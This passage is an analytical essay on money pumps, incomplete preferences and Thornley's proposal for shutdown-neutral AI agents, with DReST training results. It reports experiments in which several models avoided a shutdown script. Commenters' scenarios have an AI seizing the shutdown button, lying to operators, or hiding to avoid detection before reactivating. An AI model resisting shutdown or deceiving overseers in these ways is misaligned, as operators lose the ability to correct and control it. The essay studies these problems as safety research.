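The agent holds a ticket that wins $3 million if a die shows 1 to 4 and a coin then lands heads, a one-in-three chance overall. It would prefer this ticket to a two-in-three chance of $1 million even if the ticket cost $100.

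```
node 1: the dealer asks for $100 to go away
 ├─ pay → the ticket, less $100
 └─ refuse → the die
      ├─ 5 or 6 → nothing
      └─ 1 to 4 → node 2: the dealer offers $1 million
                   ├─ accept → $1 million
                   └─ refuse → toss the coin for $3 million
```

At node 2 the agent would take the certain million. Refusing at node 1 therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and a sophisticated agent pays $100 to avoid it. Whatever the die and the coin do, the agent is $100 worse off than if it had refused both offers. The three ways of planning now give three different results:

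| Planning | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | pays $100 | worse in every state than keeping the ticket for free |
| Naive | refuses, meaning to keep the ticket, then takes the million if offered | a lottery it ranked below the ticket at the start |
| Resolute | refuses both offers | keeps the ticket for free, but turns down a million it prefers |

DSM can't prevent this pump, because it only breaks ties. At node 2 the agent strictly prefers the million, so keeping the ticket isn't strongly maximal there. The pump doesn't assume completeness, so it also works against agents with gaps in their preferences.

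This pump works only if the agent's preference between two options reverses when it mixes both with the same third prospect. An agent that follows Lederman might instead violate independence by having a preference that turns into a gap. Such an agent avoids this pump but isn't covered by Petersen's proofs.

### Paying to avoid information

Many people also depart from expected utility when they don't know the odds. Daniel Ellsberg's example has two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in one urn are red, and the mixture in the other is unknown. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black, a pattern called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg denied that it amounts to "throwing away utility".

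*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) argues that it does. The paper, dated January 2026 and forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, covers many theories of ambiguity, but the numbers are easy to follow with one of them. Suppose the agent thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls in the unknown urn are red, and values each bet by its worst-case expected payoff. A ticket that pays $100 on red is then worth $50 for the known urn and $40 for the unknown one.

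Someone draws a ball from each urn and hides both balls. The agent holds the known-urn ticket, which carries a $1 charge. The dealer offers to go away for another dollar. If the agent refuses, the dealer will reveal whether the two balls have the same colour and then offer to exchange the agent's ticket and its charge for the unknown-urn ticket with no charge.

1. If the colours match, the known ball is red exactly when the unknown one is. Both tickets now have a worst-case chance of 40%.
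2. If the colours differ, the known ball is red exactly when the unknown one is black. The worst-case chance is again 40% for both.
3. Either way, the agent's own ticket is now worth $39 and the dealer's $40, so it would accept the exchange.
4. Before the reveal, refusing the dealer's first offer therefore means getting a ticket worth $40. Paying the extra dollar leaves one worth $48. The agent pays.

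The agent could have kept a ticket worth $49 by refusing both offers. The dealer could have charged it almost $9 and given it nothing in return except a way to avoid hearing a piece of free information.

The general argument doesn't depend on worst cases. If the agent learns that the colours match, the two red tickets are equivalent, and so are the two black ones. Suppose it learns that the colours differ. If it no longer prefers known red to unknown red, its original preference for known red disappears whatever it learns. If it still prefers known red, it also prefers unknown black to known black, because known red and unknown black now win together, as do unknown red and known black. Its original preference for known black then disappears whatever it learns. In both cases, the dealer can build the pump around the preference that disappears.

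Every move that backward induction recommends in this tree ends the trading, so the agent doesn't have to trust itself after a mistake. Earlier arguments needed stronger assumptions. Teddy Seidenfeld's argument relied on a strong form of backward induction, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's applied to naive agents. Jaffray also built a tree in which a sophisticated, ambiguity-averse agent accepts slightly less in every state, but he assumed a particular formula for valuing bets.

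A slightly different tree exploits naive and short-sighted agents. The agent starts with the unknown-urn ticket and $1. The dealer offers to exchange these for the known-urn ticket with its $1 charge. The agent accepts because it values the offer at $49 and what it already has at $41. After the reveal, it swaps back to the unknown-urn ticket but no longer has the extra dollar. A resolute agent avoids both traps, but only by keeping a ticket it would rather exchange.

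Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that after it learns something, its preferences depend only on the states that are still possible. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to agents whose uncertainty about the odds leaves gaps in their preferences. An agent that counts one bet as better only if it is better under every probability between 40% and 60% has a gap between the known and unknown tickets rather than a preference for the known one. Against such agents, Elga and Gustafsson rely on Gustafsson's money pumps for incomplete preferences, which depend on his view that options already given up can't make a choice irrational.

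## Whether avoiding losses fills the gaps

Under DSM, an agent that has swapped A (the egg and $10) for B (the album and $10) always refuses A− (the egg and $9), although it has a gap between B and A−. If this happened often enough, an agent that started with gaps might come to act as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling, meaning that repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent treats as permissible. Trammelling may not matter if the gaps are an accident, but some designers want gaps and need them to last.

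### Why a designer might want gaps

The clearest case is an agent that has no preference about when it is shut down, which Thornley (2025) proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He calls the condition it satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent up to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths.

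For example, a POST agent that cares only about paperclips prefers a one-hour life that produces 20 paperclips to a one-hour life that produces 10. It has no preference between either of these and a two-hour life that produces 1,000. This gap remains however large the improvement, unlike the gap between the egg and the album.

Thornley's first two lines of defence are to train agents that do what we want and agents that are averse to resisting shutdown. He worries that both could fail, because what we want and what counts as resisting are complicated. POST is simpler and would work even for the paperclip agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) arrives at incomplete preferences differently. It pairs each action with an instruction to shut down or not, and requires the agent's preferences about one not to depend on its preferences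 about the other.

POST concerns lives whose length is certain, but real actions only change the chances of each length. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. His example below, restated in dollars, shows the effect.

| Action | If shut down early | If shut down late | Average |
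|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $1 (90% likely) | $3 (10% likely) | $1.20 |
| Block the button | $0 (10% likely) | $2 (90% likely) | $1.80 |

An agent that maximised its average earnings would block the shutdown button, but a neutral agent doesn't, because it earns a dollar more by leaving the button unblocked, whether shutdown comes early or late.

Researchers disagree about how much such agents are needed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for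 Grok 4. Another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results don't yet show that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

### The committee's contract

Wentworth and Lorell, who treat an agent with gaps as a committee with vetoes, argue that a capable agent would get rid of those gaps. In their example, John and David share a pizza:

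- John ranks the toppings sausage, pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, cheese.
- David ranks them sausage, anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom, cheese.

The committee starts with a cheese pizza and has three chances to swap its current pizza for a random one. Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. But it has a gap between anchovy and each of those two toppings, because one member would veto a swap from anchovy and the other would veto a swap to it.

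Before the offers begin, John and David can sign a contract. John promises not to veto a swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David promises not to veto a swap of anchovy for pepperoni. The committee now has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

We can work out what they gain if each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. There are 125 equally likely series of three offers, and the table shows how many end with each topping.

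| Final pizza | With vetoes | With both promises | With David's promise binding 7 times in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |

John gains from the full contract, but David may not, because it gives him less anchovy as well as less mushroom. If David likes anchovy far more than pepperoni, he should refuse to sign.

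Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a lottery to the contract. John's promise is always binding, but a random draw at the signing decides whether David's is. If only John's promise is binding, 28 series end with anchovy. If David's is binding with probability 7/9, the average number that do is (7/9 × 19) + (2/9 × 28) = 21, the same as with vetoes. The contract's only effect is then to turn six mushroom pizzas in 125 into pepperoni, which both members prefer.

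The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third, as the egg-and-album agent does with A, A− and B. Wentworth and Lorell infer that such gaps are unstable, because an agent that can bind itself or rewrite its preferences does better by filling them. Preferences without this pattern can be represented by a utility function. If they are right, the competence that makes an AI system useful also gives it a reason to remove the gaps that were supposed to keep it safe.

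One member of the committee wants the shutdown button pressed and the other doesn't. They could agree to cause shutdown where the first has a lot to gain and prevent it where the second does. Thornley wants an agent that neither causes nor prevents shutdown.

Wentworth and Lorell point out some conditions on the argument. The members need similar beliefs about which offers are coming, or they may not find terms that suit both (although they could bet on the difference). The members also consider all future offers when they sign, but only the current trade when they use their vetoes. That would be odd in a single reasoner, but it makes sense if a designer or a training process shapes the preferences beforehand.

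### Offers the agent can't be sure of

Thornley replied that this argument depends on the veto rule. An agent that follows another rule and knows the tree can get from A to A+ through B without a contract. Wentworth answered that using a small tree implicitly assumes that many other trades will never come up. An agent in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade can't count on that, so he expected Thornley's counterexamples to matter much less there.

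Petersen responded that his results don't limit the size of the tree, and that chance nodes can represent uncertainty about offers. The pizza example supports him on losses. An agent that knows the odds can compare whole plans, and one plan gives exactly the last column of the table without a contract or a lottery. Under this plan, the agent follows the completed ranking, except that it refuses pepperoni as the third offer if the first was anchovy and the second was cheese or mushroom. Both members prefer the results of this plan to those of the veto rule, so DSM rules out the veto rule at the start.

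But the agent avoids the loss by making much the same trades across its gaps as the contract prescribes. If it can also randomise between plans, then any plan that can't be made better for one member without being made worse for the other maximises some weighted average of their utilities. Someone who watched the agent carry out such a plan could therefore think its preferences were complete. Whether its gaps have survived depends on whether we look at the plans it could have picked or at what it does.

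### Permissible plans and actual behaviour

In a part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows the tree or can assign probabilities to its possible forms. The argument uses Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require and the one it makes. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it prefers hay, because it was free to go either way. Similarly, a DSM agent that holds B and refuses A− is carrying out a plan it was free not to pick, and A− was never among its permissible endings.

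Wentworth objected that this defines the problem away. If the agent picks a plan when it is switched on and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, all the trammelling has happened at the start. He worried that an agent that picked a plan in which nobody presses the button would stop people from pressing it, even though another plan had once been permissible.

Petersen replied that permissibility matters because an agent with several permissible plans doesn't mind which of them it follows, so it has no reason to make one of their outcomes more likely than another. He agreed that this isn't enough to make an agent shut down when asked, and that Thornley's other conditions are also needed.

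He also gave a test that distinguishes a DSM agent from one with complete preferences. B+ is the album and $11.

| Options | What DSM allows |
|---|---|
| A, A+, B | A+ or B |
| A+, B, B+ | A+ or B+ |

If an agent with a complete ranking is free to pick A+ or B in the first row, it must be indifferent between them. It prefers B+ to B, so it must also prefer B+ to A+ and always pick B+ in the second row. But DSM also allows A+ there, so no complete ranking fits both rows.

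The test also works when the choices come one after another. Suppose the agent picks A or B+, then picks A+ or B, and keeps both. If it values them separately, DSM allows three results: two eggs and $21, two albums and $21, or one of each and $22. It rules out one of each with $20. An agent with complete preferences that was free to pick either option at the first choice would be indifferent between A and B+. It would therefore prefer A to B, and so A+ to B, and would never end with two albums.

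A commenter pointed out that any single run can be explained by some complete ranking. If the agent ends with two albums, for example, perhaps it ranks albums above eggs. The commenter asked why we shouldn't then build an agent with that ranking. Petersen answers that a ranking inferred from one run may wrongly predict the next. A designer who wants the gaps has a reason not to build in such a ranking, since it could make the agent prefer later shutdown to earlier shutdown.

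The test proves that DSM doesn't force agents to complete their preferences, but it can't rule out that a particular agent has done so. An agent that follows DSM and takes an album whenever the rule allows it behaves, in both rows of the table, as if it had a complete ranking with albums on top. Wentworth's standard is the one that matters for shutdown, because operators have to deal with what the agent does. A designer who wants the gaps to appear in behaviour needs a further rule for how the agent breaks ties. Thornley's proposal includes such a rule, which says that the agent should choose at random between lives of different lengths.

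### Crossing a gap to come back with more

In the single-sweetening tree, DSM makes the agent swap A for B, because it can reach A+ only through B. Critics of Petersen consider this dangerous. If the egg options stand for outcomes in which the button stays unpressed, and the album options for outcomes in which somebody presses it, then an agent that always swaps A for B is reliably acting to get the button pressed.

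One commenter imagined an AI system that goes inactive to avoid detection, after arranging to reactivate itself in better conditions. A system that passes up this scheme because part of it crosses a gap in its preferences misses a gain, while one that carries it out behaves just like a committee whose members have struck a deal.

Using the agent's starting point to break ties could make matters worse. An agent that starts with the button unpressed would then aim for the best outcome in which it stays unpressed, and might prevent people from pressing it.

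Petersen answered that DSM leaves the agent free to end with A+ or B. It does, but the first move is still compulsory. How much this matters depends partly on how we describe the outcomes. Under POST an outcome is a whole life, so a pause followed by a restart can be part of one life and need not take the agent into a different class. The agent makes the first move to get a better life of a given length, not to change the length. The move could still make shutdown more or less likely as a side effect, and DSM does not prevent this.

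Thornley relies on neutrality to rule out resistance. In the button example, the agent strictly prefers to leave the button alone. He argues that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. If resisting shutdown always leaves the agent worse off at one possible length and no better off at any other, trammelling won't make it resist.

The weak point is the assumption that resistance always has a cost. A commenter gave several cases in which it might be free:

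- The agent has idle computing time that it can use to take control of the button.
- Lying to the operators is cheaper than gathering accurate data for them.
- The button is breaking down, and letting it fail is cheaper than repairing it.

In the last two cases, the agent even saves resources by making shutdown harder, so a rule against paying to influence shutdown doesn't help.

### Options the agent didn't foresee

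Petersen's argument about permissible plans assumes that the agent gave every later option at least some thought at the start. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, believes that this is its only choice, and takes B. The dealer then offers A−, which the agent had never considered. If the agent applies DSM only to the new choice, it may take A− and end up a dollar worse off than if it had taken A.

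Petersen extends the rule to such cases and calls the result Global-DSM. The agent attaches the new tree to the old one at the point it has reached. It may then follow a plan if the plan meets two conditions:

- The plan is strongly maximal among those available now.
- No other such plan would have been more choiceworthy at the start of the combined tree.

In the combined tree, A was better than A−, while nothing was better than B, so the agent keeps the album. Petersen accepts that we can call this trammelling. The agent was free to choose between A and B, and it would be free to choose between B and A− if that were a separate choice, but now it reliably picks B over A−.

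Global-DSM can't always prevent a bad result if the agent's preferences are strongly acyclic but not transitive. The professor in the earlier example ranks full above associate and associate above assistant, but has a gap between full and assistant. Offered only the full professorship or the assistant post, they may take the assistant post. If the dean then unexpectedly offers the associate post, they must either keep the assistant post, which they rank below associate, or accept the associate post, which they rank below the full professorship. With transitive preferences, they would have taken the full professorship at the start.

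#### How far trammelling can go

Petersen proves several limits on trammelling for trees without chance nodes. Two of them use comparability classes, which are sets of options that the agent can compare with one another but not with anything outside the set.

- Proposition 7: if the new tree contains only outcomes that were already available, no trammelling occurs. The agent stays free to choose between any outcomes it was free to choose between before and can still reach.
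- Proposition 8: if the agent's preferences are transitive, it stays free to choose between available options that have gaps between them, provided it ranks no option of any kind above them.
- Proposition 9: if comparability is transitive too, there are at least as many options between which the agent always stays free as there are comparability classes.
- Corollary 2, which Petersen also calls Proposition 10: under the same conditions, if the best options from some number of classes are available, the agent is free to choose between at least that many options.

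In this example, one class of options is the egg with $9, $10 or $11, and the other is the album with the same amounts. The best options, A+ and B+, are those with $11. The table shows what Global-DSM allows after four histories.

| First choice | Agent takes | Unforeseen offer | What it may end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | A− | B |
| A or B | B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A or B+ | A | B | A |
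| A or B | B | A+ or B+ | A+ or B+ |

The first and third rows contain trammelling. In the second row the agent stays free to choose between A+ and B, because it has never turned down anything better than either. The agent is always free to choose between A+ and B+, whatever its history, because it can never have turned down anything better than either.

This guarantee covers only one of the nine ways to pair an egg option with an album option, the pair in which each option is the best in its class. For each of the other eight pairs, some history can make the gap act like a preference, though the agent may never go through such a history. If the sums of money had no upper limit, neither class would have a best option and the guarantee would cover no pairs.

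Propositions 9 and 10 also depend on comparability being transitive, which it often isn't for ordinary gaps. Suppose the agent prefers the egg plus a million dollars to the album. It can then compare the egg plus a million dollars to both the album and the egg plus $10, but it still can't compare the egg plus $10 to the album. Thornley's gaps fit the condition better because no improvement closes them. If a POST agent can compare all lives of the same length, each length forms its own class.

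Petersen leaves one case open, in which the agent meets options it didn't foresee in a decision tree that also contains chance nodes, though he suspects his main conclusions would still hold. Most real agents are in this position, because they can't list everything that might happen and are unsure about much of what they can list.

### Training agents to have gaps

An engineer can try to train an agent to satisfy POST by rewarding it for varying the length of its life. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to do this called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same small world many times and collects coins. On run i, it gets this reward for a coin of value c:

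λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen a life of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen a long life in seven of its first ten runs and a short one in three. On the eleventh run, the usual reward for coins is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81 in a long life and by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 in a short one. The agent can't observe or remember the lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them and does best by choosing at random.

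The early experiments used tabular agents, which store a separate entry for each situation. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to neural networks and language models. The neural networks moved around grids where shutdown came after a fixed number of steps unless they pressed a button to delay it. In one grid, the agent could collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An updated account of these experiments, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, contains further results.

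The researchers measured two things in grids that the agents hadn't seen in training:

- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent splits its choices evenly and 0 if it always picks the same length.
- Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

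DReST agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, both scored 0.74 on usefulness, and scored 0.75 and 0.77 respectively on neutrality. An agent that picked one length about 79% of the time would score roughly 0.75 on neutrality. To the researchers' surprise, the DReST agents were more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C. The researchers suggest that random choice helped prevent overfitting to the training grids.

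The researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short life and a good and a bad long life. The researchers then tested the models on 500 prompts about new kinds of task. The average probability Qwen gave to the long lives fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% afterwards, and Llama's fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. After training, both models almost never picked a bad option, so each scored close to 1 on neutrality and usefulness.

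A harder test, similar to the button example, used another 500 prompts. In these, the models could make a longer life more likely, but doing so lowered their score at every possible length. The training prompts had contained no choices of this kind.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 62% | 59.4% |
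| Qwen, after DReST | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 42% | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 23% | 0.0% |

The large drop in the last column matters most if Qwen always takes its most likely option. If it samples from its probabilities instead, it would still pay to influence shutdown in about three cases out of ten.

Control prompts helped the researchers check what the models had learned. Qwen roughly followed the intended pattern. It favoured influencing shutdown when this raised its score at every length, was nearly indifferent when it made no difference, and weakly avoided it when it lowered its score. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. It may have learned partly to avoid anything to do with shutdown timing, which could be safe but would make it less useful. In an earlier version of the experiment with a smaller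 Llama model, DReST cut how often the model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

### Losses in trained agents

Usefulness overlaps with opportunism. A model that scores 1 on usefulness never picks a life when a better one of the same length is available, so it misses no sure gain in a single choice. The agents in the grids miss about a quarter of the available coin value.

The usefulness score doesn't count coins that the agent could have collected by living longer. Thorstad objects that this hides a loss. Suppose a short life offers one coin and a long life offers 100. An ordinary agent presses the delay button and collects 100, while a perfectly neutral one averages 50.5. Both get the maximum usefulness score. The neutral agent misses nothing by its own preferences, because it has a gap between the two lives, but its owner loses almost half the coins on average. *Towards shutdownable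 agents* acknowledges that expected coins would be a better measure of usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in this sense too, and the researchers plan to test that.

None of these experiments tests an agent on a money pump. A simple one would let the model either take a short life with a score of 10 or go on to a second choice, between a long life with a score of 10 and a short life with a score of 9. A model that had only learned to split evenly at each choice would end up with the short life scored 9 in a quarter of runs, but a model that had learned to pick a length first and then the best life of that length would never end up with it. We can't tell from the published scores which of these the models would do.

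Training for random choice also doesn't teach an agent to keep track of what it has turned down. Under DReST, the agent can't see the lengths chosen in earlier runs, whereas to follow DSM it needs a record of the options it gave up within a run. An agent can meet both requirements, but an engineer would have to build or train the ability to keep that record separately.

Thornley answers the worry about money pumps with resolute choice. If engineers can train an agent to stick to its plans, the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. He also says that a POST agent's preferences are complete in deployment, so money pumps that depend on gaps won't work against it. In the real world, the agent is never certain how long it will run, so every action gives each length some chance, and Neutrality+ can rank any two such actions.

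But neutrality can expose the agent to another kind of pump. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, the agent earns nothing and is equally likely to be shut down early or late. On heads, it chooses between two jobs.

| Job | If shut down early | If shut down late |
|---|---|---|
| P | $10 (90% likely) | nothing (10% likely) |
| Q | $12 (10% likely) | nothing (90% likely) |

After heads, a neutral agent prefers Q, which earns more if shutdown comes early and the same if it comes late. Before the toss, it also has to account for the chance of tails. If it plans to take P, the overall chance of early shutdown is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, and its average earnings in that case are 0.45 × $10 / 0.70 = $6.43. If it plans to take Q, the chance is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, and its average earnings are 0.05 × $12 / 0.30 = $2. It earns nothing in a late shutdown under either plan. So it prefers P before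 the toss, though the same standard makes it prefer Q after heads.

A dealer can make money from this reversal. Suppose the agent gives early and late shutdown equal weight, one simple way to ignore their probabilities. The plan to take P is then worth about $3.21 and the plan to take Q is worth $1. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take Q, so before the toss it will pay the dealer a dollar to withdraw Q, leaving it with a plan worth about $2.21. It could have had P for free by refusing both the dealer's offer and Q.

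This works like the Independence Money Pump. It requires no gaps, DSM can't prevent it, and a resolute agent escapes only by turning down a job it prefers. An engineer who relies on neutrality should therefore test the agent in decision trees where a chance event comes before the choice, as well as in trees that exploit gaps.
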